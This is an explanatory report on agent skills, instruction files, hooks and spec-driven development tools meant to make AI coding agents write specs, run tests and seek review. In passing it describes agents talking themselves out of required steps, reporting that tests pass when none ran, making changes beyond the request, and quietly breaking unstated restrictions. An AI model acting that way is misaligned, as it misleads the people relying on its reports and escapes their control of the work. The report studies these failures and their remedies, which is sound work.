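# Agent Skills and Specification-Driven Development as Remedies for Skipped Specs, Tests and Reviews

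## Coding agents, skills and specifications

Agent skills and spec-driven development are two methods for getting AI coding agents to work the way careful software engineers do. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands until it judges the task done. Many engineers complain that agents write the code but skip the specification, the tests and the review by a colleague. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agent Skills*, an essay on his own collection of skills, that "AI coding agents skip those parts by default." A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, made before the code and used to guide and judge it.

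A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads into its context when a task calls for it. In spec-driven development, the agent builds from a specification, a plan and a task list instead of from the chat. Two competing remedies rely less on written procedures. One runs automatic checks that the agent cannot skip, and the other shortens the instructions and gives the agent facts about the project.

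### One session, from request to pull request

A coding agent needs a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, context and limits. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, and it has a fixed maximum length.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request, such as an online shop owner's request to let customers enter the code TEN for ten percent off. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, the project's rules and the request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a search for the file that adds up prices. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt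 and queries the model again. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model returns a message instead.

In the shop, the agent might find the right function, edit it, and finish with a message that discount codes now work. The new function could look like this:

```python
def total(prices, code=None):
    amount = sum(prices)
    if code.upper() == "TEN":
        amount = amount * 0.9
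    return amount
```

An agent could start editing without writing a specification. This function accepts `ten` in lowercase and takes ten percent off everything, including goods already on sale, though the owner asked for neither behavior. Without a specification, the agent makes these decisions in the code, and the owner may first learn of them from a customer.

The model could skip the test run after the edit. When a customer enters no code, `code` has no value, and the function crashes on its third line. The shop's existing tests might well expose this, but the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not a test has run.

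Finally, review could be skipped. The agent may save its change directly to the main copy of the code, or a colleague may approve the change without reading it.

Agents do not always leave these steps out. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the loop has three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The shop owner's request did not mention tests, but Claude Code's default instructions tell the model to run them before it declares work complete, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) notes. Whether the agent runs tests therefore depends on text that the model reads, since the loop itself does not require it.

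An agent can also lose instructions during a long session. When the conversation nears the context limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An owner therefore cannot count on an early instruction such as "always run the tests" to last the whole session.

### Tests, coverage and continuous integration

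A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code and checks the result. For the discount, it could be a single line:

```python
assert total([40, 60], "TEN") == 90
```

In test-first development, the programmer writes this line before the discount exists, watches it fail, writes the code that makes it pass, and then tidies the code.

A regression is a change that breaks behaviour that worked before. Suppose the shop already had a test that an order of two items priced 40 and 60, with no discount code, comes to 100. The test passed yesterday and fails today because the new function crashes on that order.

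Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. The body of the function has four lines. A test with an unknown code such as FIVE runs three of them, or 75 percent, while the test with TEN runs all four. Full coverage can still miss bugs. The TEN test passes, but the function crashes for every customer who has no code.

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that others can review before anyone merges it. The shop's pull request might be titled "Add discount code TEN" and show the changed lines next to the old ones. A reviewer could ask in the pull request what happens when the customer leaves the field empty.

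In continuous integration, developers merge small changes often, and a server builds the software and runs the tests on each one. On this pull request, the server would run the old test and report the failure, whatever the agent had done beforehand. A team can turn that report into a gate, a point that work may not pass until a check succeeds or a person approves. But the server runs only the tests that somebody wrote, so if nobody had written one for an order without a code, the broken function would go through.

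### The skill file

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that contains at least a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a short header, which must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary text, with no required format. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents and templates. A small skill for the shop could read:

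```markdown
---
name: bug-fix
description: Fixes bugs test-first. Use when the user
  reports a crash or a wrong result.
---
1. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
2. Run it and confirm that it fails.
3. Change the code until the test passes.
4. Run scripts/all-tests.sh and report the output.
```

The last step supplies an exit criterion, the evidence that must exist before a step counts as finished.

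Skills load in stages. At the start of a session, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). The full instructions load when the model matches the task to the description or the user calls the skill by name. Agent Skills recommends keeping these instructions under 5,000 tokens. Any further files load only if the work needs them. Twenty skills of the maximum recommended length would take up about 2,000 tokens at the start of a session instead of 100,000.

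Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates these stages with a skill for PDF documents. The model sees the skill's description, reads `SKILL.md`, and then opens `forms.md` because the user wants to fill in a form. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The agent can run the script without loading the script or the PDF into its context, and the extraction works the same way every time.

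This design saves context, but it relies on the model to recognise from the description that a skill applies. Agent Skills therefore gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. A skill can fail because the model never loads it, or because the model reads it and doesn't follow the steps.

### Instruction files and hooks

An instruction file contains project rules that the agent reads in every session. Claude Code's instruction file is called CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the shared format AGENTS.md, which has no required fields and typically lists build commands, test commands and style rules. The sample AGENTS.md file includes an instruction to add or update tests for changed code "even if nobody asked". Large projects can have additional instruction files in subfolders, and the file nearest to the code takes precedence.

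The whole CLAUDE.md file stays in the context whether or not it is relevant to the task. Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines, saying that extra lines use up tokens and make the model follow the important rules less closely. It also recommends keeping facts in the file and moving procedures into skills.

A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, whatever the model decides. In Anthropic's guide to hooks, one example reformats each file after the agent edits it. Another blocks edits to protected files, such as the `.env` file where projects often keep passwords, and returns the reason to the model. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* says that a written rule against editing that file is "a request, not a guarantee", while a hook that blocks the edit is enforcement. Some hooks use a model to make the decision, so the check always runs but its result can vary.

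| | Instruction file | Skill | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Every session, from the start | When the task matches the description, or the user calls it | At a set event, such as a file edit |
| What enters the context | The whole file | The description, then the full text on use | Nothing, unless the hook returns output |
| What carries it out | The model | The model | The harness |
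| Example in the shop | The command that runs the tests | The four steps for fixing a bug | A test run after every edit to the price code |

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

Researchers need a common benchmark to tell whether any of this improves the code, and SWE-bench Verified is one of the most widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a set of 500 real issues (bug reports or change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human programmers have already resolved each issue in a pull request that included tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

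After the agent finishes, the evaluators run two groups of tests on its change. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch regressions. The issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolution rate is the share of issues resolved. In one issue, the `kernS` function from the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test in the first group checks that the function now returns that expression.

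The score depends only on whether the finished code passes the hidden tests. An agent gets no extra credit for writing a specification, running tests or asking for a review. A remedy could therefore transform how an agent works without changing its resolution rate.

OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best score stood at 80.9 percent in February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark that month, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests, for example, import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce some of the fixes or issue texts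 from memory.

These faults weaken the absolute scores more than they weaken a comparison of one model with and without a given remedy, because they affect both sides of the comparison. But a model that remembers the fix has little need for a specification or a test, so the comparison may understate how much the remedy helps with unfamiliar work.

### The tools of 2025 and 2026

Most of these tools appeared within a few months of 2025. Amazon Web Services released a preview of Kiro, a programming environment built around specifications, on 14 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). AGENTS.md emerged in August from a collaboration between OpenAI, Google and three other makers of coding tools, according to Osmani's *Lesson 15*, part of a course on coding agents. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit for working from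 specifications, on 2 September. Anthropic launched skills on 16 October and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, which let other companies' agents use the same files.

Public collections then grew very quickly. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Skills-Bench* that the website Skills.sh listed over 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September. They point out that anyone can install a skill immediately and that there is no standard test of whether it helps.

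There are four competing views on what to do when coding agents skip steps, though many teams combine them. Osmani and others who favour skills want engineering practice written out as procedures that end in evidence, such as a passing test run. GitHub and other advocates of spec-driven development trace the problem to vague requests, and want to settle what the software must do before the agent writes any code. Those who favour enforcement argue that a model can fail to follow any written rule, so whatever must happen every time belongs in a hook or another gate outside the model. The last group holds that every added instruction weakens the effect of the others, and would give the agent a few facts about the project and leave the method to the model.

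## The case for writing engineering practice into skills

Addy Osmani, an engineering lead at Google Chrome, released a collection called agent-skills on 15 February 2026, according to AlphaSignal's *How AI Agents Follow Senior-Engineer Production Workflows* (2026). He explained his reasoning in an essay that May. Jesse Vincent had released a similar collection, Superpowers, in October 2025. Both think an agent will work more like a careful engineer if its context contains the working method as a series of steps.

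### Osmani's argument

The essay starts from the observation that much of senior engineers' work doesn't appear in the diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer sees. They state their assumptions, write the spec, split the work into pieces small enough to review, choose the dull design and keep evidence that the result is correct. An agent asked for a feature writes it without doing this other work. Osmani concludes that somebody has to put the missing work back, and he uses skills to do it.

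He also says that the steps are invisible and that agents skip them for the same reason a junior engineer would: "The reward signal points at 'task complete'". A reward signal is the score that a model's attempts receive during training, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the score depends only on whether the finished code works, writing a spec first earns no extra score.

Anyone can check whether agents skip tests by counting test runs in their session records. Checking Osmani's explanation for why they do would require knowing how companies score their models in training, and he offers no evidence on that. The explanation is plausible, since benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give no credit for writing a spec. But an agent might also skip tests because its context included no instruction to test. Claude Code's default instructions do include one, so the claim that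 agents skip tests "by default" can't be equally true of every harness.

Osmani's remedy could work even if his explanation is wrong, because a written procedure might help regardless of why an agent skips tests. The explanation matters more for how long developers will need the remedy. If the habit comes from training, companies could train it away by rewarding tests and specs, and a newer model might not need the skill. Until then, the skill would have to counteract a habit that training reinforced.

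### Five design principles

Osmani's first principle is "process over prose". He says that an agent given a 2,000-word essay on testing will produce plausible text and skip the actual testing, so he writes each skill as a sequence of steps. Unlike "tests should cover edge cases", a step such as "run the new test and show that it fails" gives the agent a specific action and produces output that a person can look for.

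Osmani most wants other teams to copy the anti-rationalization table, which lists excuses for skipping a step alongside a written rebuttal to each. One excuse is that a task is too simple to need a spec, and the rebuttal is that it still needs one, but five lines are enough. His reason is that language models are very good at writing plausible arguments that a particular change needs no review. What a model writes during a session usually stays in its context and affects what it writes next, so such an argument can lead it to skip the step. The table puts the rebuttal into the context beforehand. AlphaSignal counted such tables in 20 of the 22 skills that the collection held in May 2026.

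The third principle is verification. Every skill ends with an exit criterion, such as a clean build, a passing test run or a reviewer's approval, and "seems right" never counts. In Osmani's view, the agent generates the work, so the signal that the work is finished has to come from outside the agent.

He loads skills in stages because, he writes, "every token loaded into context degrades performance somewhere". Advocates of fewer instructions start from the same premise but disagree with him about whether general engineering procedures are worth the tokens.

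The last principle, scope discipline, is that an agent should change only what the user asked it to. An agent fixing the shop's discount code shouldn't also rewrite the shipping calculation. Osmani calls this the biggest factor in whether a team can merge an agent's pull request, though he gives no figures.

Scope discipline doesn't fit well with his main claim, because an agent that modernizes three unrelated files while fixing one bug is not taking the shortest path. The collection therefore addresses at least two failings, skipped checks and unnecessary changes, and a reward for finishing the task explains only the skipped checks.

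### A bug fix under the test-first skill

The test-first skill in Osmani's collection is *Test-Driven Development*, published under his GitHub name, addyosmani. Suppose nobody wrote a test for an order without a discount code, the shop's broken function went live, and a customer has now reported the crash.

Under the skill, the agent begins by finding out how this project runs its tests. It looks in the configuration files and the documentation instead of assuming a common default. In the shop, the command might be `pytest`. Then, before touching the function, the agent writes a test that reproduces the bug:

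```python
def test_order_without_code_costs_full_price():
    assert total([40, 60]) == 100
```

It runs the test, which fails with an error showing that `code` has no value to convert to capitals. This is the crash that the customer saw.

The failure matters because a test can miss the bug it is meant to catch. If the agent had written `total([40, 60], "")` instead, the test would have passed at once with the bug still in place, because Python can convert an empty piece of text to capitals without an error. The skill lists any new test that passes on its first run as a red flag.

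Next comes the smallest change that makes the test pass:

```python
    if code and code.upper() == "TEN":
```

The agent reruns the same test, tidies the code if needed, and runs the shop's full test suite to check for regressions.

| Step | Evidence it must leave |
|---|---|
| Find the test command | The command, from the project's own files |
| Reproduce the bug | A new test, and output showing that it fails |
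| Fix the bug | Output showing that the same test passes |
| Check everything else | A full test run that passes, with no test skipped or disabled |

An agent making a one-line fix may use the excuse "This is too simple to test". The table's rebuttal is "Simple code gets complicated", followed by the point that the test documents the expected behavior. Another agent may have tried an order by hand and seen the right price. The rebuttal there is that a manual check doesn't last, and tomorrow's change could break the order without anyone noticing. Osmani evidently expects some agents to check too much, because the table also covers running the tests again "just to be extra sure". Repeating the command adds nothing unless the code has changed.

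For complex bugs, the skill suggests that the main agent start a subagent, a separate agent with its own context, to write the test that reproduces the bug. The fix isn't in the subagent's context, so the subagent can't tailor the test to it.

A reviewer can check all this in the session record, which should show a failing run before the edit and a passing run after it. But the agent also ticks off the skill's closing checklist, and another of the red flags is a report that all tests pass when no tests ran. A false report could go through if nobody reads the record.

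### From definition to shipping

The collection divides software work into a sequence of six phases: define, plan, build, verify, review and ship. The agent settles the spec, breaks it into small tasks, builds one thin slice at a time, tests it, has it reviewed and releases it. A user can start a phase with a command such as `/spec` or `/review`, or let the agent load skills as needed.

A person normally approves each phase before the next one begins. *Define → Ship, one command per phase*, on the agent-skills website, also describes a faster route. With `/build auto`, the user approves the plan once and the agent carries out every task, still testing each one and pausing when something fails.

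addyosmani's *Using Agent Skills* is a skill, called the router, that the agent uses to choose other skills. Its decision tree leads from a new feature to the spec skill and from a broken program to the debugging skill. A bug fix might need only debugging, test-first development and review, while the full sequence for a feature has sixteen skills.

The router also sets rules that apply throughout. One is that the agent lists its assumptions before any substantial piece of work, so that the user can correct them. In the shop, that list might have included "TEN also applies to goods already on sale", and the owner could have objected before the agent wrote any code.

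Before release, the `/ship` command starts several reviewer subagents at once. agent-skills' *Production-grade skills for AI coding agents* lists four: a code reviewer, a security auditor, a test engineer and a web-performance auditor. Each returns a report, and the main agent merges the reports into a decision on whether to release. japurcell's *ship*, a user's adaptation with three of these reviewers, gives more detailed rules. A critical finding blocks release unless the user accepts the risk, and the agent must write a rollback plan before it can recommend release.

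The agent may skip the reviewers if the change touches at most two files, is under 50 lines long and doesn't affect logins, payments, data access or configuration. The fix to the discount function is well within the size limits, but the agent has to decide whether a checkout price counts as "payments".

### How Superpowers gets an agent to load its skills

Vincent's collection, *Superpowers*, covers many of the same practices. According to its project page, the agent asks what the user is trying to do, presents a design in short sections and waits for approval. It then writes a plan made of tasks that take two to five minutes each. A fresh subagent can carry out each task, and a review then checks the result, first against the spec and then for code quality. Vincent's test-first skill is stricter than Osmani's because it requires the agent to delete any code it wrote before the test.

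Skills help only if the model opens the skill files. Superpowers therefore comes with initial instructions to check for relevant skills before any task, under the slogan "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions". In some harnesses, a hook or an extension adds these instructions to the context at the start of every session. The extension for the Pi harness adds them again after Pi replaces a long conversation with a summary.

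Vincent also changed how he describes each skill. The Agent Skills specification asks for a description of what a skill does and when to use it, but *Writing Skills*, which Vincent publishes on GitHub as obra, allows the description to say only when to use the skill. His reason is that an agent that finds a summary of the steps in the description follows the summary and doesn't read the skill. For example, an agent that sees the description "Fixes bugs test-first" might write a test and a fix but miss the instruction to watch the test fail.

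The extra process takes more time and money. In Open Source Ready's *Managing AI Coding Agents with Jesse Vincent* (2026), Vincent recalls that Claude originally built a to-do app in 15 seconds, but the app lost its data when the user reloaded the page. After he changed the prompt, Claude worked through five phases with full test-first development, which took 25 minutes and cost about $20.

Few people would want that for a trivial change, and later versions adjust the process to the task. UT Austin's *Superpowers* (2026), a set of lecture slides on version 6.3.0, describes three paths. A throwaway experiment needs only a question worth answering, a limited change needs a short design in the chat, and a structural change to the system needs a written spec and a plan. On every path, the agent waits for a person's approval before implementing anything.

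### Testing whether agents obey

Vincent tests his skills by trying to make agents violate them. Playbooks' *Testing Skills With Subagents* is a copy of his early instructions. The tester gives an agent a tempting situation without the skill and records its excuses word for word. The tester then writes the skill to counter those excuses and repeats the situation with the skill in place.

In one scenario, the agent reads that it has spent three hours on 200 lines of code that work. It is 6 p.m., dinner is at 6:30 and a code review is due at 9 the next morning. The agent has just realized that it forgot to write the tests first. It can delete the code and start again tomorrow, commit the code now and add tests tomorrow, or spend 30 minutes writing tests now. Only deleting the code counts as obeying the skill.

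The scenario combines a deadline, wasted effort and tiredness because Vincent found that agents that resist a single pressure give in to several at once. He told the MLOps Community that he believes agents can be manipulated in the same ways as people, and he compares his approach to the sales techniques in Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*.

The agent at first chose to write the tests afterwards, saying this would achieve the same goals. Vincent added a section on why the order matters, but the agent made the same choice, now saying it was following the spirit of the rule. He then added the principle "Violating letter is violating spirit," and the agent chose to delete the code, citing that principle. After six rounds of revision and more than ten different excuses, Vincent reported 100 percent compliance under maximum pressure.

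That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Vincent doesn't name the model or say how many times he ran the test, and he tested the final wording on the kind of scenario he had used to write it. The agent also chose from three options in a story, where choosing "delete the code" deletes no real work. An agent in a real session might act differently. The test also doesn't measure whether obedience produces better software. Many engineers would think it sensible to keep 200 working lines and spend half an hour testing them.

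Vincent's later rules for writing skills are much more careful. They require at least five runs of each wording, a comparison run with no guidance, and a person who reads every apparent violation. Vincent also reports that prohibitions can backfire. When the problem was the shape of an agent's output, listing what to avoid produced clearly more unwanted content than describing what the output should contain, and seemed to do worse than no guidance. Vincent still recommends prohibitions and rebuttals for an agent that knows a rule and breaks it under pressure, so the finding doesn't count against Osmani's tables. It does show that adding a sensible-sounding instruction can make an agent's output worse.

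### Whether a written rule can bind the model

The model may ignore a rebuttal because it is still only text. No text in a context can guarantee discipline that "the agent cannot talk itself out of", which Osmani asks for at the end of his essay. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide on OpenAI's developer site, lists a skipped step among the ways a skill can go wrong.

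Vincent's method allows for this. When an agent breaks a rule, the tester asks it how the skill could have been clearer, and one of the three expected answers is "The skill WAS clear, I chose to ignore it". His remedy is to add a stronger principle, which makes the skill longer. The notes with Playbooks' copy suggest instead accepting that the rule needs a different control, such as a human gate or automation.

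Small failure rates also add up over a long procedure. Osmani says that a complex feature might activate eleven skills. If an agent followed each skill 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, it would follow all eleven on only about 57 percent of features. The 95 percent is an illustrative figure, but studies have measured how often agents carry out written procedures. Osmani says that on long runs the scaffolding has to be "enforced rather than suggested".

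In his description of the harness, he gives that job to hooks, which he calls "the deterministic enforcement layer". According to AlphaSignal, one hook in his collection loads the router at the start of each Claude Code session, others store copies of documentation, and another protects marked blocks of code when the agent is simplifying a file. But none of these checks that a failing test came before a fix. AlphaSignal recommends the collection to Claude Code users but calls it "Opt-in scaffolding, not enforcement", and notes that several other harnesses run it without hooks.

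So the case for skills can only be that an agent is more likely to run the tests if it has just read a procedure that ends with running them. That is reasonable, and it can be true even if training rewards only finished tasks, because models also learn to follow instructions and an exit criterion changes what counts as finishing.

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed on this point. One argued that models are "trained as task completers", so users should describe the outcome they want, not the process. Another replied that models are instruction followers that rush to complete tasks without enough information. On that view, a process helps because nobody can fully describe the outcome in advance.

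Some practices have to remain as text. A program can check that the tests pass, but it can't easily judge whether an assumption was worth raising with the owner. Vincent advises authors to automate any rule that a program can check and to save written skills for matters of judgment.

### Odell's criticism

Den Odell, a staff engineer at Canva, thinks that most published skills add nothing. In *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab* (Odell, June 2026), he describes loading a popular collection of skills on good engineering practice, which he doesn't name, into Claude Code. He ran some everyday tasks, then removed the skills and ran the tasks again, and writes that "the output was identical."

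Odell proposes testing any skill that consists only of instructions by asking whether a language model could have written it. If so, the model already has the knowledge, and the skill wastes tokens repeating it. "Write tests before code" fails this test. Odell also found a widely starred collection whose first commit accidentally included the instructions for having Claude Code generate its skills.

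The skills he does recommend contain something the model lacks. One explains a command-line tool for the monitoring service Datadog, whose options a model can't reliably guess. Another includes code for handling spreadsheets along with its instructions. He reports that the largest gain in a benchmark by the company Tessl came from a skill for an obscure tool called snipgrapher. The skill raised the agent's score from around 52 to 88 percent.

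Osmani had already offered an answer in an essay published a month earlier. A model has read about Hyrum's Law, he writes, but doesn't apply it when designing an interface. (Hyrum's Law holds that users will come to depend on everything a program observably does, promised or not.) His skills are meant to get the model to carry out practices it already knows. Odell accepts that a skill might bring up known advice at the right moment, and that anti-rationalization sections might do something the model wouldn't do by itself. But he objects that publishers hardly ever measure this, while a skill certainly uses tokens and its procedure may not suit the task.

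Odell's own experiment can't settle the matter, because he doesn't name the model, list the tasks or say how many runs he did. He also compared the output, and two sessions can produce the same code even if only one of them ran the tests. The difference would show up only if the code had a bug that the tests could catch. On the other hand, if the skills rarely change the finished code, the extra steps bring users little benefit.

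Enthusiasm doesn't settle the question either. Osmani's collection went from about 27,000 GitHub stars on 4 May 2026 to 60,055 by mid-June, and Superpowers had 271,100 by August, but users can star a repository without installing anything. On Hacker News, one commenter was impressed by agent-skills on a new project, while another had removed Superpowers because it was "slowing things down" and the planning modes built into Claude Code and Codex were good enough.

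A third commenter explained that such reports prove little. An engineer may install a workflow, see the agent follow it and get a good result, but a plain spec with acceptance criteria might have produced the same result. In May, AlphaSignal found no controlled experiment on Osmani's collection. The project has since said on its website that its skills are "measured, not asserted", and it describes checks on the files' structure, on whether the right skill loads, and on records of real runs. Such checks can show that an agent followed a skill, but not that the skill improved the code.

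Vincent's rule about comparison runs would answer part of Odell's complaint. He tells authors not to write a skill if an agent without it already avoids the mistake the skill is meant to prevent. Under that rule, a test-first skill is worth having for a model that otherwise writes the code first, and its owner should delete it once a newer model writes the test first without being asked.

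## The case for writing the specification first

An agent can follow a test-first skill exactly and still build the wrong thing, because no general procedure can specify whether the shop's TEN code should apply to goods already on sale. Advocates of spec-driven development think many of an agent's mistakes begin with gaps like this one, which are best found before any code exists.

### How agents fill the gaps

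GitHub attributes the problem to how people use coding agents. It argues that language models are "exceptional at pattern completion, but not at mind reading", so a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" forces the model to guess at what could be thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the developer often doesn't find out until deep into the implementation.

A human colleague is more likely than an agent to ask what an unclear request means. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, give the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague will probably want to know how fast and under what workload, while an agent may pick an answer and return code that looks right. One developer told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Once the code exists, it is hard to tell the developer's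 decisions from the agent's, and the spec is the one document the developer can review before then.

Errors are said to be easiest to fix in the spec because nothing has been built on them yet. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on getting agents to ask better questions, warns that later work may build on an unnoticed wrong assumption, making it harder and harder to correct. If the spec says the photo app keeps every upload at full size, changing that means editing one sentence. A year after launch, it could mean converting every photo in storage.

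Figures for the saving are scarce. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes a financial services company whose teams kept building services that failed when combined. The company had them write and review a description of each interface before coding, and the teams reported that interface changes then took 75 percent less time. Piskala doesn't name the company or mention AI agents in this case. A testing tool also rejected any build that didn't match the description, so early review may not explain the whole reduction.

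*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents fill gaps without asking. The benchmark has 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, each with one complete version and six versions in which something is vague or missing. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) attempted them in four harnesses. With complete instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0 percent of runs and kept to its restrictions in 98.7 percent. When the restrictions were left out of the instructions but still used in scoring, agents completed the task in 77.5 percent of runs and kept to the restrictions in 4.7 percent.

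A low compliance score was almost inevitable, because an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen and the benchmark deliberately included tools that break the rules. More importantly, completion didn't fall, so a user who checked only whether the work got done would have noticed nothing wrong. When the instructions left out the goal, by contrast, agents completed only 13.8 percent of runs, which is hard to overlook. This suggests that a spec is most useful for stating limits and prohibitions, because nothing visibly goes wrong when one is missing.

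The agents rarely asked for missing information. They requested clarification in roughly 9 to 11 percent of the incomplete runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw.

Agents can be trained to ask questions instead of relying on a full written spec, but *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or declines as an agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user grows. Choosing the right questions helps, since the paper's own model, CLARITI, matched GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A written spec can also show the developer a decision that the agent didn't think to ask about, and teammates and agents in later sessions can read it after the chat is gone.

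### From one sentence to four

Piskala works through GitHub's photo request in more detail. The agent has to guess the file format, permissions, size limit, storage location and compression. He then replaces the request with a four-sentence specification. He recommends describing success through examples of inputs and outputs, or through "Given, When, Then" scenarios. The last column shows one way to test each sentence.

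| Open question | Sentence in the specification | Possible acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Which files may users upload? | JPEG or PNG, up to 10 MB | A 9 MB PNG uploads, but a GIF and an 11 MB JPEG do not |
| Where do the photos go? | Into S3, Amazon's online storage, under a name that begins with the user's ID | After user 42 uploads a photo, S3 holds a file whose name begins with 42 |
| Who may delete a photo? | Only the person who uploaded it | Ben cannot delete Ana's photo, but Ana can |
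| Does the app shrink photos? | Yes, to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side | A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels comes out at 1,024 by 768 |

As a scenario, half of the deletion test could read:

```gherkin
Scenario: Another user tries to delete a photo
  Given Ana has uploaded a photo
  When Ben asks the app to delete it
  Then the app refuses
  And Ana can still open the photo
```

Tools such as Cucumber can run a scenario like this against the app, once a developer has written the code behind each line.

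Writing the tests also exposes what the four sentences leave open. The request was for photo sharing, but none of them covers who may see a photo. The agent would have to guess, and a wrong guess could make private photos public. The deletion rule lets only the uploader delete a photo, so the app's owner can't remove an illegal one. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would pass the test and still build a serious fault into the app. Piskala calls this pitfall false confidence, because a passing test shows only that the software matches the spec.

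The sentence about S3 doesn't really belong with the others. Piskala wants the specification to cover what the software does and a separate plan to cover how, and the app's users don't care where their photos are stored. If an advocate's four-sentence example mixes the two, developers will probably find them hard to separate too.

### From constitution to code in Spec Kit

Spec Kit adds templates and commands to a project, and the developer runs the commands inside an ordinary coding agent. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* lists nine commands for a production feature and five for a smaller one.

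The first command writes the constitution, a set of principles for every later step. A photo app's constitution might require the app to validate all user input. The developer then describes what the feature should do and why, and the agent drafts the specification. An optional command has the agent ask about anything underspecified, such as who may see a photo, and add the answers to the specification.

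Next, the developer chooses the technology, and the agent writes the plan. The choice of S3 belongs in this step. The agent can also produce a checklist for judging the spec, which GitHub calls "unit tests for your requirements". Only a reviewer should tick its items. The agent then breaks the plan into tasks, ordered so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. Another optional command looks for conflicts between the spec, the plan and the tasks.

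If any checklist items are still open, the agent asks the developer before it starts implementation. It then works through the task list. A final command, `converge`, compares the finished code with all three documents and adds a task for each gap it finds. The developer repeats implementation and `converge` until no gaps remain.

| Stage | What the person approves | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
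| Constitution | The principles for every change | The agent neglects a principle or applies it too zealously |
| Specification | Whether this is the software they want | The draft contains a guess that the person overlooks |
| Plan | The technology and the real-world constraints | The agent plans to build something that already exists |
| Tasks | Whether the pieces add up to the whole spec | A rule in the spec appears in no task |
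| Implementation | Each small change to the code | The agent departs from the spec and still ticks off the task |

Spec Kit requires no formal signature at any stage. The developer in effect approves each result by running the next command, even without having read that result. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compares the checklists to a "definition of done" for each stage but notes that a model interprets them and may not respect them. The agent that runs `converge` could also misread the same sentence it misread while coding.

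### Kiro's three documents

Kiro uses fewer files. The agent writes `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`, and a person approves each document before the next phase.

The requirements document contains user stories, which briefly state what somebody wants and why. Each story has acceptance criteria in the "Given, When, Then" form. For the photo app, one story would be that a user wants control over their own photos, with the Ana and Ben scenario as one of its criteria. When Böckeler tried Kiro in September 2025, her design document covered the architecture, the data, error handling and the testing strategy. Each entry in the task list ended with the numbers of the requirements it served, and she could run the tasks one at a time and look at the changes.

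Numbering the requirements makes omissions easier to spot. If no task refers to the deletion rule, the agent has probably left it out. But even if a task refers to the rule, the agent may implement it wrongly, and it takes a test to catch that. Kiro can derive tests from the requirements, although this step is optional.

### Three levels of spec-driven development

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that people used "spec-driven development" for different practices, which she separated into three levels. In spec-first work, the developer writes a spec for the current task and may discard it afterwards. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the spec and edits it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the spec, and the agent generates the code from it.

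Böckeler placed Kiro at the spec-first level because every example she found used a spec for a single task. She also classed GitHub's Spec Kit as spec-first, although GitHub's description of its specs as living documents sounds spec-anchored. Spec Kit created a new branch (a separate line of work on the code) for every spec, and she concluded that a spec lasted as long as one change request. Only Tessl, then in private beta, explicitly aimed for the spec-anchored level, and it was experimenting with spec-as-source. It paired each spec with one code file and could mark that file with a warning not to edit it.

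Both of the larger tools have since changed their approach. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* now tells teams to choose whether to keep each spec as a historical record, maintain it as a living contract, or revise it based on discoveries in the code. As of October 2026, Kiro's documentation describes one living spec per feature.

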